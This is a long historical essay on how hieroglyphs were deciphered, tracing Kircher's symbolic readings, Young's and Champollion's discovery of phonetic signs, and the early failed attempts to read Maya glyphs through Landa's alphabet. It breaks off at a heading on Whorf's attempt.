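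Kircher took his etymologies too far. Josephus explains the name Moses, as someone saved from the water, using the Egyptian word for water. Kircher accepted this and also connected "music" with water. (Moses more likely comes from the Egyptian for "born of", as in the royal name Thutmose.) He also thought that the Greeks had taken their letters from the Copts, when the Copts had taken most of theirs from the Greeks, and that the Coptic letters came from hieroglyphs. To support this he drew some twenty hieroglyphs of his own, including an ibis with its beak between its legs, which became the letter A. Only the extra letters that the Copts took from demotic, such as the *f*, go back to hieroglyphs.

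Kircher tended to read even Coptic as symbols. Coptic scribes shortened the word for "Lord" to two letters with a line above them. Winand shows that Kircher mistook the first letter for an O, ignored the line, and explained the O and C as pictures of the sun and moon. He then found an O and a C on Domitian's obelisk, inside what he took for an altar with a human figure, actually the sky goddess Nut, stretched across it.

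### The water sign

Kircher came closest to a phonetic reading with the zigzag line that represents a ripple of water. He connected the sign with the Coptic word for water, *mōou*, and with the letter M, which he thought had developed from the sign. Some scholars, including the Egyptologist Erik Iversen, have credited him as the first European to find the sound of a hieroglyph. Winand agrees that Kircher recognised, in this one case, that a hieroglyph could represent the sounds of a particular language.

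Beinlich disagrees, because a single ripple stands for *n* and only a group of three ripples writes *mw*, "water". In his view, Kircher noticed a chance resemblance between the zigzag and the letter M, then looked for a Coptic word to do with water and found one. Kircher's result was wrong, and he had not reached it by reading the sign.

Kircher's value, *m*, is right for the three ripples but wrong for the single one, and he never used it to read a word. In "words spoken by Osiris", where the ripple is the *n* of "by", he translated the ripple as "the moisture of nature". Eco attributes this to Kircher's belief that pictures acquired sounds only later, in the alphabets that other peoples developed from them. On this view, the sound *m* belonged to the letter M, so Kircher had no reason to look for it on an obelisk.

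### How other scholars received him

Other scholars accepted Kircher's view that Coptic continued ancient Egyptian much more readily than his hieroglyphic translations, though they found plenty of fault with his Coptic books. Peiresc was disappointed that he did not go on to publish the Coptic Bible, which was not published until 1716. Guillaume Bonjour, a better Coptic scholar, criticised his explanations at the end of the seventeenth century. Winand writes that Kircher worked too fast, confused similar letters and owed a good deal to Obicini's preparatory work. Still, his view of Coptic became widely accepted, and Champollion later depended on it.

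Opinion of the translations was divided from the start. The English physician Thomas Browne doubted that anyone would get further into the subject than Kircher had. The philosopher Leibniz called him an incomparable man, worthy of immortality, although he was writing to Kircher himself. According to the London Review of Books review of *Egyptian Oedipus*, Descartes thought him "more charlatan than scholar" and refused on principle to read his books. Most scholars who did consider the translations rejected them.

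People also told stories in which pranksters sent Kircher invented signs and he translated them. The oldest version Beinlich could find is in a letter of 1699, almost twenty years after Kircher's death, and he thinks the stories are fiction. No letter between Kircher and Andreas Müller, the scholar usually named as the culprit, mentions such a trick. The stories are believable because Kircher's method would have produced translations of invented signs as readily as of real ones.

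Egyptologists were harsher still once they could read the texts. Champollion told his students in 1831 that Kircher had not believed his own translations and had cited authors who never existed. Adolf Erman, the leading German Egyptologist of his day, called him a charlatan and quoted "the life of things" without the last sign or any of Kircher's reasons, and later popular books copied the quotation. Beinlich objects that a charlatan knows his claims are false, and Kircher plainly did not. The charge about his sources is harder to dismiss. He often supported a difficult point by citing an Arabic author named Abenephius, whose authenticity remains uncertain. Winand notes that the words Kircher attributes to Abenephius match Kircher's own argument almost exactly.

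Stolzenberg grants that Kircher handled evidence loosely, but denies that he was an eccentric left over from the Renaissance. The usual evidence for that view is that he trusted the writings attributed to Hermes Trismegistus a generation after the scholar Isaac Casaubon showed, in 1614, that they dated from the early Christian era. Stolzenberg replies that Casaubon disproved Hermes's authorship of the texts, but not that Hermes had existed and possessed secret wisdom. Most of Kircher's critics shared his belief that Adam had been a philosopher, that all nations descended from Noah, and that hieroglyphs were symbols of sacred mysteries.

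This reassessment is persuasive, and it also explains why Kircher's failure did so little damage to the symbolic theory, which remained dominant until at least the early eighteenth century. Scholars mostly doubted that he had found the key, but they could reject all his translations and conclude only that he had given the symbols the wrong meanings.

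## Young, Champollion and the discovery of phonetic hieroglyphs

Hardly anyone tried to read hieroglyphs in the decades after Kircher, but in the eighteenth century scholars began to see them as a more ordinary kind of writing. William Warburton, an English clergyman, argued in a religious treatise of 1738–1741 that writing had developed from pictures, and that the Egyptians had invented hieroglyphs for practical use, not to hide religious secrets. He translated no hieroglyphs, and his argument did not challenge the belief that the signs stood for ideas.

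In 1762 the French scholar Jean-Jacques Barthélemy guessed that the oval rings in many inscriptions enclosed the names of kings or gods. French soldiers later called the rings cartouches, after their gun cartridges. Barthélemy was right, but according to Robinson's *Reading the Rosetta Stone* (2023), a chapter of a biography of Thomas Young, he relied on two false observations, one of which was that the signs inside the rings differed from all other hieroglyphs. The Danish scholar Georg Zoëga counted the signs and found too few for each to stand for one word. In 1797 he suggested that some were phonetic, but he did not try to find out which, because he thought Europe had too few texts.

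### The Rosetta Stone

French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone in July 1799 while rebuilding a fort near the Egyptian town of Rosetta, and the British took it when the French army surrendered in 1801. The stone carries a decree of 196 BC in which Egyptian priests honour Ptolemy V, a thirteen-year-old king of the Greek dynasty that then ruled Egypt. The Greek text ends with an order for the priests to set up the decree in "sacred", "native" and Greek characters. Scholars therefore knew that the hieroglyphs at the top, the demotic in the middle and the Greek at the bottom had the same content, although not word for word.

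The hieroglyphic text on the Rosetta Stone was the most damaged, and the only royal name left in it was Ptolemy's, so the first researchers concentrated on the demotic. In 1802 Antoine-Isaac Silvestre de Sacy, a leading French orientalist, and Johan David Åkerblad, a Swedish diplomat, looked for groups of demotic signs that recurred in about the same places as Ptolemy's name, which occurs eleven times in the Greek. The names they found had roughly as many signs as the Greek versions had letters. By matching signs to letters, Åkerblad drew up an alphabet of 29 signs, about half of them correct, and he used his knowledge of Coptic to recognise several ordinary words.

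Both men then held the two usual wrong theories, one about each script. They assumed that demotic was alphabetic throughout, partly because Plutarch had credited the Egyptians with twenty-five letters, and that hieroglyphs expressed only ideas.

De Sacy later made an exception for foreign names. In 1811 a pupil who was studying Chinese told him that Chinese writers wrote foreign names, such as those of Jesuit missionaries, with characters used only for their sound, and added a special mark to show this. De Sacy suggested that the cartouche marked Greek names such as Ptolemy in the same way. Most Europeans thought Chinese characters stood for ideas, so the comparison explained how a script of ideas could include a few signs for sounds, and it left the old view of all other hieroglyphs unchanged.

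### Young's reading of Ptolemy

Thomas Young, an English physician and physicist, began studying the Rosetta Stone in 1814. He copied hundreds of Egyptian texts and noticed that some demotic signs resembled the corresponding hieroglyphs. He then found papyri that contained the same text in more and less cursive forms, so he could trace how a picture was reduced to a few strokes. In August 1815 he told de Sacy that the demotic alphabet scholars were looking for had never existed. He concluded that demotic mixed letters with signs derived from hieroglyphs.

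The hieroglyphic text of the Rosetta Stone has six cartouches. Three contain the same short group of signs, and the other three contain that group followed by many more signs. Young read the short ones as the name Ptolemy and the long ones as the name plus a title found in the Greek text, "living for ever, beloved of Ptah". He matched the hieroglyphs in the name with their demotic counterparts, borrowed sound values from Åkerblad, and looked for supporting Coptic words. He published the result anonymously in 1819 in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article "Egypt".

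| Sign | Young's value | Young's reason | Champollion's value in 1822 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square block | P | matches Åkerblad's demotic *p* | P |
| Semicircle | T | matches Åkerblad's demotic *t* | T |
| Knot | none | scribes often left it out | O |
| Lion | OLE | matches Åkerblad's *lo*; Coptic has similar words for a ram and a stag | L |
| Shape with a sloping end | MA or M | refers to "place", Coptic *ma* | M |
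| Two feathers | I or E | match three strokes in the demotic | Ē |
| Bent line | OSH or OS | probably means "great" | S |

Young's sound values for the signs combined to give *Ptolemaios*. But he knew the name in advance and could have assigned its sounds to the signs differently, so he needed a second name to test his values.

Young tried to read a cartouche at Karnak that he correctly identified as that of Berenice, a Ptolemaic queen. He took the first sign for a basket, which is *bir* in Coptic. He read an oval as "to", which is *e* in Coptic, a wavy line as *n*, and two feathers as *i*. He called the next sign, a little footstool, superfluous, and got *ke* from a Coptic word for the goose that followed, which made *Birenice*. In fact the oval is a mouth and stands for *r*, and the footstool supplies the *k*. He compared the spelling to the "ludicrous mixtures of words and things with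 which children are sometimes amused". He thus recognised the rebus principle, but expected it to produce whole syllables.

From the two names Young got thirteen sound values. Robinson counts six as right, three as partly right and four as wrong.

Young didn't apply even his good phonetic values consistently. In temples at Ombos and Dendera, while looking for a queen named Arsinoe, he found a group made up chiefly of a quadrant of a circle, two feathers and a bent line. He suggested that the quadrant was a lentil, because the Coptic for "lentil" is *arshin*. He had already given sounds to the feathers and the bent line in Ptolemy's name, but he thought they could not represent sounds here because the signs sometimes appeared in a different order. Three years later, Champollion gave the three signs the values K, Ē and S, which spell the beginning of "Caesar".

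### Why Young kept sounds for foreign names

Young repeated the Chinese comparison in his entry on Ptolemy, and noted that the mark for a foreign name in some modern Chinese books looked much like the ring around a hieroglyphic name. He had also hoped to find phonetic signs elsewhere in the script, but gave up because scribes spelled the same words in so many ways.

Young's ideas about language may also have held him back. As a young man he had developed a theory of how the voice forms sounds, and he thought that it implied rules for writing them down. The historian Jed Buchwald discusses Young's work in a 2018 lecture, *Thomas Young and the Decipherment of Egyptian Hieroglyphs*, whose abstract, published by the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, refers to notes that Young made in the summer of 1814. Buchwald argues that because of this background Young could never have accepted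 that Egyptian signs represented sounds before Alexander the Great conquered the country, since in his view they could only represent words.

Young also found symbolic explanations for signs whose meaning he had worked out correctly. He saw that the ripple of water, which Kircher had translated as moisture, appears in every line of the hieroglyphic text on the Rosetta Stone, although the decree never mentions water. He concluded that the sign usually meant "of", "to" or "for". This reading was an advance, but he explained it by saying that the picture had once shown liquid flowing from one object to another, and that only the idea of connection had survived. The simpler explanation is that the sign stands for *n*, and *n* is the Egyptian for "of".

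Young came equally close with the goose. He saw that it stood between two names and concluded that it must mean "son", but he then repeated Horapollo's story about the bird's courage in defending its offspring, though he remarked that this would have made it a better symbol for a parent.

Young even proposed a phonetic reading of an Egyptian king's name. He read one cartouche as "Remesses", from the Coptic words *re*, "sun", *mes*, "birth", and *shesh*, "pair". Davidson (2023) argues in *At the British Museum* that Young might have reached Champollion's conclusion first if he had paid more attention to the last sign, the same bent line that he had read as *os* in Ptolemy's name.

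Young's article suggests that he was further away. He applied the name to the obelisk at Heliopolis, which belongs to Senusret I, who lived centuries before any Ramesses. In the preceding entry he had derived *shesh* from a pair of raised arms, so he was probably reading the arms and not the bent line. He had found the right Coptic words for the first two parts of the name but attached them to the wrong king. He read each picture as a whole word, so he had no letter to try out elsewhere.

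### Ptolemy against Cleopatra

Jean-François Champollion, seventeen years younger than Young, knew Coptic far better. As a student in Paris he had copied manuscripts, sought out Coptic priests and begun his own grammar and dictionary of the language. Yet as late as 1821 he thought that none of the Egyptian scripts was phonetic. Even his September 1822 *Letter to M. Dacier*, which made him famous, begins by claiming that demotic and hieratic signs, like hieroglyphs, "indicate the ideas not the sounds of the language".

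By then Champollion accepted that demotic scribes had spelled foreign names by sound. He had also shown that demotic signs came from hieratic ones, and hieratic signs from hieroglyphs, so some hieroglyphs should also have been used to spell foreign names by sound. To find them he needed two known names with several letters in common, and the Rosetta Stone had only one known name.

The second name came from an obelisk that the English collector William John Bankes had shipped from Philae. The Greek inscription on its base was a petition from priests to King Ptolemy and two queens, both called Cleopatra. The obelisk itself had a cartouche of Ptolemy, with the same signs as on the Rosetta Stone, followed by a cartouche that ended in signs for the feminine. Champollion argued that this second cartouche had to be Cleopatra's, and compared the two names sign by sign.

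| Sign in Cleopatra | Letter | In Ptolemy's cartouche |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | K | absent, as it should be |
| Lion | L | fourth sign, the L |
| Feather | E | doubled, for Ē |
| Flower with a bent stem (Young's knot, really a lasso) | O | third sign, the O |
| Square block | P | first sign, the P |
| Hawk | A | absent, as it should be |
| Open hand | T | a semicircle instead |
| Mouth | R | absent, as it should be |
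| Hawk | A | absent, as it should be |

This is much better evidence than Young's reading of Ptolemy. The lion, feather, lasso and block appear where the Greek spelling requires them, the hawk appears twice because Cleopatra has two *a*s, and the signs for letters missing from Ptolemy's name are also missing from his cartouche. The only mismatch is the *t*, written with a hand in Cleopatra and a semicircle in Ptolemy. Champollion proposed that the two were homophones, different signs for the same sound.

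Champollion's claim that different hieroglyphs could stand for the same sound was risky, because a decipherer who can always add another homophone can explain away any failure. But he had independent evidence for several of his pairs. Two different hieroglyphs for *s* correspond to a single character in hieratic manuscripts, and scribes used them interchangeably in copies of the same text. He could also use Coptic to explain why a sign had its sound. The mouth stood for *r* because the Coptic for "mouth" is *ro*, and the hand stood for *t* because "hand" is *tot*. For the lion, which he read as *l*, he cited *laboi*, a Coptic word for "lioness" from one of Kircher's word lists.

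Champollion then tested the letters on other cartouches. One from Karnak had nine signs, six of which he could already read, giving A-L-?-S-E-?-T-R-?. He filled the gaps with *k*, *n* and *s* to get *Alksentrs*, for *Alexandros*, and found the same spelling in demotic. The newly identified *n* sign depicts a ripple of water.

Each name Champollion read gave him more letters for the next. He then read the names of Berenice and of Roman emperors from Augustus to Antoninus Pius, and the emperors' titles often matched the Greek ones on coins struck in Egypt. The title *autokrator* appeared as AOTOKRTR, AOTKRTOR, AOTAKRTR and even AOTOKLTL. Read as sounds, these are all the same word, with the vowels written inconsistently and, in the last, *l* in place of *r*.

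The readings also settled a dispute over the age of a carved zodiac at Dendera. Champollion read *autokrator* in a cartouche next to it and concluded that the Egyptians had carved it under Roman rule.

### Ramesses and Thutmose

All of these readings were compatible with de Sacy's rule, since every name and title was Greek or Roman. To overturn the rule, Champollion had to find the same sounds in Egyptian words. According to Hermine Hartleben's 1906 biography, he did so on 14 September 1822, while looking at copies that the architect Jean-Nicolas Huyot had made of inscriptions in Egypt.

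1. A cartouche from Abu Simbel had four signs. The first was a disc, which he took for the sun, in Coptic *re*.
2. The last two signs were identical, and he knew them as the *s* of Ptolemy. The name was therefore *re*-?-*s*-*s*.
3. Manetho, an Egyptian priest who wrote a history of his country in Greek, lists kings called Ramesses. The missing sound should then be *m*.
4. On the Rosetta Stone the supposed *m* and *s* appeared together where the Greek text refers to a birth, and the Coptic for "birth" is *mise*.
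5. A second cartouche began with an ibis, a known symbol of the god Thoth, followed by the same *m* and *s*. This made *Thoth-m-s*, or Thutmose, another of Manetho's kings.

De Sacy and Young thought scribes used signs for their sound when a name meant nothing in Egyptian and so gave them no idea to draw. The names Ramesses and Thutmose did not fit this rule. Both are Egyptian, made up of a god's name and a form of the verb "bear", and kings used them roughly a thousand years before the first Ptolemy. A scribe with a script of ideas could have drawn both parts, but Egyptian scribes drew the sun or the ibis for the god and spelled the rest by sound. They used the same phonetic signs on the Rosetta Stone to write the ordinary word "birth".

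How much of this happened on one day is uncertain. In the famous scene, Champollion rushes into his brother's office, cries "Je tiens mon affaire!" ("I've got it!") and collapses from exhaustion. Fournet (2022) traces the scene to a biography published in 1856. The Egyptologist Stéphane Polis, in *Deux siècles après Champollion*, treats the collapse as part of the legend.

Contemporary sources mostly do not record how Champollion reached his conclusion about native names, a problem that Buchwald and Diane Greco Josefowicz discuss in *The Riddle of the Rosetta* (2020). Champollion's writings suggest that a list of kings from the temple at Abydos and Huyot's copies were both important. The five steps above are therefore a plausible reconstruction, and he may have taken them in another order or over a longer period.

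### What Champollion claimed in 1822 and in 1824

Champollion addressed the *Letter to M. Dacier* to the secretary of the Académie des Inscriptions et Belles-Lettres in Paris. He dated it 22 September 1822 and presented it to the Académie on 27 September, with Young in the audience. Its full title refers only to the phonetic hieroglyphs that the Egyptians used for the titles and names of Greek and Roman rulers, and the letter doesn't mention Ramesses or Thutmose. Champollion calls Egyptian writing "essentially ideographic" and the expression of sounds a secondary device, which he too compares with the Chinese way of writing foreign words.

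Near the end of the *Lettre à M. Dacier*, Champollion argues that the Egyptians could not have invented their phonetic signs to write Greek, because the signs suited Greek so badly. They left out most vowels, did not distinguish *d* from *t* or *g* from *k*, and confused *l* with *r*. He also says he is certain that scribes had used the same signs for sounds in much older texts, and promises the evidence in a later work. But his examples of this older use are again names, of peoples, countries, cities, rulers and foreigners. Polis thinks that Champollion could already read the names Ramesses and Thutmose, had not yet worked out all the consequences, and probably did not want to expose an unfinished system to criticism.

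Over the following months Champollion found the name of Antinous, a favourite of the emperor Hadrian, spelled by sound without a cartouche. He and the orientalist Antoine-Jean Saint-Martin also examined a vase with the name of the Persian king Xerxes in both hieroglyphs and cuneiform, which confirmed that phonetic signs were older than Greek rule. Both names were foreign, however, so they did not show that Egyptians spelled their own words by sound. A comparison with Chinese had supported the old rule that only foreign names were spelled this way. A new study by the French sinologist Abel Rémusat undermined that comparison by showing that Chinese made extensive use of phonetic characters.

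Champollion's best test of whether hieroglyphs stood for sounds was to compare texts that seemed to have the same content and note where one scribe had used a different sign from another. If they did, signs that replaced each other should have the same sound. He checked his list of these signs against the alphabet he had derived from Greek and Roman names, and the two agreed. Someone who thought hieroglyphs were symbols of ideas had no reason to expect that two signs that both wrote *s* in a Roman emperor's name would also replace each other in Egyptian prose.

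Champollion announced these results in April 1823 and published them in 1824 as the *Précis du système hiéroglyphique*. The *Précis* claims that phonetic signs occur in Egyptian inscriptions of every period and in ordinary words. Champollion describes the script as figurative, symbolic and phonetic all at once, in the same text, the same sentence and almost the same word. He illustrates the mixture with the many ways in which scribes wrote the cartouches of Ramesses II. He also admits that he had long shared the mistaken belief that the script recorded ideas, until the facts forced him to give it up. Historians usually date the decipherment to the *Letter*, but he rejected the symbolic theory and gave his reasons in the *Précis*.

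### Objections and the dispute over credit

Many scholars were unconvinced by Champollion's system. Edme Jomard, a veteran of Napoleon's expedition, and the German orientalist Heinrich Julius Klaproth attacked it, and Gustav Seyffarth, another German, promoted a rival system until his death in 1885. Young admired much of Champollion's work but doubted some of his conclusions. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, the opponents disputed whether the script was mainly phonetic, perhaps even alphabetic, and the argument died down as scholars accepted a revised form of Champollion's system.

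The other argument, about who first found the sounds of particular hieroglyphs, has never quite ended. In a note to the *Letter*, Champollion credits Young with four correct values and says that Young got the rest wrong because he was looking for whole syllables. He does not mention that Young had already identified the feminine ending, which Champollion used to recognise Cleopatra's cartouche.

Young replied in 1823 with a book whose subtitle offered his own "original hieroglyphic alphabet", as extended by Champollion. Champollion answered that he would never recognise any original alphabet but his own. In the *Précis* he acknowledged Young's work, but said he had reached his results independently, without having seen the Britannica article. But he had cited the article in the *Letter*, by volume and date, so he knew of it by September 1822. It is still unknown whether he had read it before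 he compared Ptolemy with Cleopatra.

Polis suspects that Champollion owed Young something, since he took such trouble to play down Young's progress. In a separate article, Polis (2022) also notes that Champollion's accounts of his predecessors helped establish the standard list of Egyptology's founders, in which only Champollion comes out well. The two men were sometimes on good terms, though. In the late 1820s Champollion, by then a curator at the Louvre, spent hours showing Young its demotic papyri.

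Champollion probably did learn from Young, but this explains little of his success. Young published correct values for several signs in 1819 but made little further progress with hieroglyphs, because he did not expect the signs to stand for sounds in Egyptian words. Champollion shared that view until at least 1821 and made rapid progress after he abandoned it. He could then use his knowledge of Coptic to check ordinary words as well as names.

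### What Champollion still had wrong

Many phonetic hieroglyphs stand for two or three consonants, but Champollion believed that each stood for a single sound. In the name Ramesses, he read the middle sign as *m* and the next as *s*. The middle sign actually stands for *ms*, and the sign after it repeats the *s*. He still got the right name, because *m* followed by *s* gives the same reading as *ms* with a repeated *s*. Scribes often added such repeated consonants, which made the mistake hard to notice. The mistake caused trouble when scribes left the repeated consonants out. The shortest spelling of "good", for example, is the *nfr* sign alone, and a reader who gives that sign only one consonant loses the other two.

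Champollion had more than 200 phonetic signs for a small number of sounds, and critics could reasonably object that such an alphabet could be made to spell almost any word. He also assumed that classical Egyptian was closer to Coptic than it is. The Egyptologist Francis Llewellyn Griffith later compared the difference to that between Latin and French. Some of Champollion's transcriptions were good Coptic, but most were meaningless or impossible.

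Champollion died in 1832, before he could correct these errors. Karl Richard Lepsius, a Prussian scholar who had learned Egyptian from Champollion's grammar, corrected them in 1837 in an open letter to Champollion's Italian colleague Ippolito Rosellini. Lepsius reduced the list of single-consonant signs to thirty (Egyptologists now count twenty-four) and explained the signs for two and three consonants and the signs that repeat a sound. In 1866 he found the Canopus Decree, another inscription in hieroglyphs, demotic and Greek, but with all three texts largely intact. Comparing its hieroglyphs with the Greek confirmed the system beyond reasonable doubt.

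### What the symbolic view had right

Two of the three kinds of sign in the *Précis*, the figurative and the symbolic, would have been familiar to Kircher. The sun disc in the name Ramesses represents the sun god, and the ibis in Thutmose represents Thoth. In July 1822, before he had worked out the native names, Champollion pointed out that in a text beside the Dendera zodiac, pictures of stars accompanied words related to stars. He later called such signs determinatives, and they work as the symbolists had believed every hieroglyph did.

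The Egyptians also made use of the pictorial form of their signs. Davidson warns against replacing the old prejudice with an Egyptological one that sees only words on temple walls. In some scenes, for example, a god holds an ankh to a king's mouth. The ankh stands for three consonants and writes the word "life", so the god seems to be giving the king both the word and life itself. When Egyptian artists painted a man beside a beehive, they drew every bee in the exact form of the hieroglyph for "bee" or "honey", and Davidson asks whether these are bees or the same word written many times.

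## Landa's Maya alphabet and the failed phonetic readings

Nobody has found a Maya text with a translation beside it, like the one on the Rosetta Stone. The nearest equivalent is a page about Maya writing by Diego de Landa, the missionary who burned Maya books. In the 1560s Landa tried to record a Maya alphabet, but the Maya did not have one, and he unknowingly recorded part of a syllabary. Between 1864 and 1942 scholars tried to read Maya texts using his page, mostly by treating the signs as letters. Their failures helped persuade leading specialists that the glyphs did not record sounds.

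### Landa and his informants

Landa, a Franciscan friar, arrived in Yucatán in 1549. According to UNC Libraries' *Diego de Landa (1524–1579)*, he became fluent in Yucatec, the Mayan language of the region. In 1562 he held an auto-da-fé, a public sentencing ritual of the Inquisition, at Maní, where he believed he had found evidence of human sacrifice. He then had to go to Spain to answer a charge that he had usurped a bishop's powers. The Council of the Indies cleared him, and in 1573 he returned to Yucatán as its bishop. While in Spain, around 1566, he wrote an account of Yucatán and its people.

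Landa's original manuscript is lost. The surviving text is an abridgement that passed from one copyist to another, and Kettunen and Helmke think it probably includes work by other writers. A copyist drew its glyphs around 1616, according to the Penn Museum's *maya hieroglyphs*. The French priest Charles-Étienne Brasseur de Bourbourg found this copy in a Madrid library in the winter of 1863–64 and published it a few months later, with a French translation, as *Relation des choses de Yucatan de Diego de Landa*.

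Landa says that the Maya used "certain characters or letters" in their books. The missionaries found many of these books and burned them all because they saw nothing in them but superstition and the devil's lies. The burning greatly distressed the Maya. Landa then gives "an a, b, c", with 27 signs set out under Spanish letters. Some letters have several signs, including three for *a*. He adds that the Maya language does not have the letters missing from this list, and that young people who have learned Spanish letters no longer use the old characters.

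### What the scribes heard

Landa seems to have gone through the Spanish alphabet, saying the name of each letter and asking for the Maya character. The scribes had no characters for letters, so they wrote the syllables they heard.

The Spanish name of the letter B is *be*, pronounced roughly "bay". *Be* is also the Yucatec word for "road", which the scribes wrote with a sign showing footprints on a path. They drew this sign for Landa, and he recorded it as B. A reader who takes it for the consonant *b* alone leaves out the vowel.

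The signs that Landa labelled *ca* and *cu* appear where K and Q fall in the Spanish alphabet, and *ca* and *cu* are the Spanish names of those letters. For these letters, the scribes wrote the syllables that scholars now spell *ka* and *ku*. Landa's list also has a separate *ku*, because Yucatec distinguishes a plain *k*, which missionaries wrote as *c*, from one made with a catch in the throat, which they wrote as *k*. Landa himself therefore labelled three of his "letters" as syllables.

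The best evidence in Landa's account is a word that he thought the scribes had spelled oddly. He asked for *le*, "noose", and explained that it had two letters. They wrote three signs and then added a fourth, and he transcribed the result as *e, l, e, lé*. The Spanish name of L is *ele*. If Landa spelled the word aloud and then pronounced it, he said "ele, e, le", and the scribes wrote exactly what they heard, e-le-e-le. An online exhibit by Tulane University gives a slightly different explanation, that the scribe wrote *ele* and then repeated it, which would also mean he wrote down what he heard.

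Landa came close to seeing this. He explained the first *e* as the vowel that the letter *l* "brings before it", which is true of the letter's Spanish name but has nothing to do with Maya spelling. He gave a similar reason for the *a* that the scribes put before *ha*, "water". The Spanish name of H is *hache*, with a silent *h*, so the scribes heard an *a* first. But he attributed both spellings to the Maya way of writing.

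Landa got a better result when he stopped naming letters. His last example is *ma in kati*, "I do not want to", written "in parts" as ma-i-n-ka-ti. This is ordinary syllabic spelling. Four of the five signs end in a vowel, and the fifth, the *n*, would have had a silent vowel, like the last *a* in ba-la-ma, "jaguar". The scribe may have been fed up with Landa's questions, as the Tulane exhibit suggests, or Landa may simply have asked for a short sentence.

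### The attempts to use the alphabet

Brasseur, who had discovered Landa's book, wrote in his preface that without it the American inscriptions might have remained a mystery for ever, as the Egyptian ones might have without the Rosetta Stone and Champollion. He compared the signs with two of the surviving Maya books, now in Dresden and Paris, and found all of Landa's calendar signs but only about a dozen of the phonetic ones. He read a few words, such as *ahau*, "lord", and suspected the rest was in an older language or another dialect. He thought the last *le* in Landa's example might be a copyist's mistake.

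He soon gave up this caution. In 1869 he published part of the Maya book now in Madrid and interpreted the texts as describing the sinking of part of the American continent. He called the letters "expressive images of the cataclysm", treating the same signs as both an alphabet and a set of symbols. The American linguist and anthropologist Daniel Brinton dismissed this interpretation in 1870. In *The Ancient Phonetic Alphabet of Yucatan*, he accepted that Landa had recorded a true alphabet, and expected scholars to decipher the inscriptions "before many years" once they had a good dictionary of old Maya.

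Brinton preferred the work of another French scholar, the Count de Charencey, who had used Landa's letters on the Tablet of the Cross, a carved panel at the ruined city of Palenque in southern Mexico. One group of signs there, according to de Charencey, reads as follows:

- *u*
- *ku*
- *ku*
- *l*
- *ca*
- *nab*

He took this to mean "of Kukulcan", the feathered serpent god of Yucatán.

He read *u* and *l* as letters, *ku* and *ca* as syllables, and *nab* as a whole word, the Maya for the palm of the hand, which he thought the sign depicted. He had no rule for choosing among these kinds of value. His reading also leaves an extra *ab* at the end of the name. He started at the upper right and worked down and to the left, although Maya texts run from left to right. In a neighbouring group he got *honabku*, which he took for Hunabku, "the only god". Brinton called the wrong vowel "a discrepancy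 of no great moment".

Brinton pointed out that the name Kukulcan, if correct, would date the buildings of Palenque to after the ninth century, when the god's worship reached Yucatán. Scholars can now read the dates on the tablet, which place it in the late seventh century. De Charencey could not check his reading against these dates. He could choose between letters, syllables and words, pick a reading direction and overlook a vowel, so he was likely to find a famous name eventually.

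An alphabet also encourages its users to think it is complete. Landa's 27 signs are a small part of the roughly 200 syllabic signs that scholars now recognise, and he recorded no logograms outside the calendar. Anyone who believed there were only about 27 letters had to explain every other sign as a variant of one of them, and the alphabets of the following decades contained a great many variants.

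Brinton's *A Primer of Mayan Hieroglyphics*, a handbook of the 1890s, reviews these alphabets. The French scholar Léon de Rosny listed 29 letters in 1883, Augustus Le Plongeon 23 in 1885, and F. A. de la Rochefoucauld 27 in 1888, along with a volume of translations that Brinton considered pure fancy. The American Hilborne Cresson thought that each sign stood for a consonant that could be read with any vowel before or after it. With five vowels, each sign would have ten possible readings, and a group of three signs would have a thousand. Cresson also let each consonant change into others of the same class, which made the number of possible readings much higher.

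The most prominent of these researchers was Cyrus Thomas of the Bureau of Ethnology in Washington, who had done valuable work on Maya numbers. In 1892 he announced that he had found the "key" to the glyphs, and the next year he published signs for twenty letters and many syllables. Brinton thought that a working key with so many values should have produced results quickly, and that its failure to add anything to what scholars knew of the inscriptions showed it was useless. This was a fair test, since Champollion had read dozens of names within months of getting his first letters right.

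De Rosny had come much closer in 1876, before he published his alphabet. He knew other writing systems well and concluded that Maya writing combined logograms with phonetic signs. In the Madrid book he noticed a two-sign glyph that accompanied a picture of a turkey. The first sign was Landa's *cu*, and the Yucatec for "turkey" is *cutz*, so he suggested that the glyph might spell *cutz*. Kettunen and Helmke credit him with this reading, which Knorozov also reached in the 1950s. To test the reading, de Rosny needed to find the second sign in another word, as Champollion had done with each new letter. No one tested Maya readings this way systematically for another seventy-five years.

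### Scholars who saw a syllabary

Brinton changed his mind about the alphabet within a decade. In March 1879 he wrote to Charles Rau, who was preparing a book on the Palenque tablet, that he doubted whether it was an alphabet. He thought Landa's signs more likely stood for "compound sounds, syllabic or partly so" and were fragments of a much larger set. Landa had obscured their purpose by arranging them like the Latin alphabet. Rau printed the letter in his book, where few people noticed it.

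This is essentially the modern view, but Brinton did not use it to read any glyphs. *Daniel Brinton's Letter on Landa's Alphabet*, a post on the specialist blog Maya Decipherment, suggests some reasons. Philipp Valentini's 1880 attack on the alphabet as "a Spanish fabrication" may have discouraged him. Brinton was also about to begin a large series of editions of Native American literature, and he may have wanted to leave the details to Thomas.

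By the time of the *Primer*, Brinton had moved away from the idea and called the script chiefly ideographic, with an occasional rebus of the kind Aztec scribes used. He said that Landa's alphabet had been of little use, though he still took it as proof that the Maya had some form of phonetic writing.

Frans Blom, a Danish archaeologist who ran the Middle American research department at Tulane University in New Orleans, reached the same conclusion in a different way. In December 1928 he wrote to a colleague that he leaned towards the idea that the glyphs expressed sound, and that nobody could get much further without knowing Mayan languages properly. Two months later he was trying to prove that five or six glyphs were phonetic. His working notes have not survived.

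In a 1933 talk, Blom quoted a Spanish colonial report on the city of Mérida that the earlier alphabet-makers had not used. It stated that the Maya had characters "of which each letter was a syllable", so someone in colonial Yucatán had already described the script correctly.

In *The Conquest of Yucatan* (1936) Blom imagined Landa's interview and explained three of his letters:

- **A.** Landa kept repeating the sound until his informants drew a turtle's head, because "turtle" is *ac* in Maya.
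- **B.** They heard *be* and drew a footprint, the sign for a road.
- **X.** The missionaries used this letter for the sound *sh*. The scribes heard something like "shay", the Maya for "vomit", and drew a man's face with dots in front of the mouth.

Brinton had looked at the same drawings in 1870. He recognized the footprints and described the X as a face with breath coming from its mouth. Blom did better because he looked up the Maya word for the picture. He explained the X as a rebus, an explanation that works only if Landa's informants were writing syllables.

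Blom correctly predicted that Landa's page would be pivotal once scholars studied it alongside old Maya dictionaries. He offered three explanations of signs in Landa's list but published no readings of Maya texts. He also wrongly thought that Maya was a language of one-syllable words. He did no more work on phonetic signs after the 1930s, and in the 1950s he described new inscriptions only in terms of their dates.

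### Whorf's attempt

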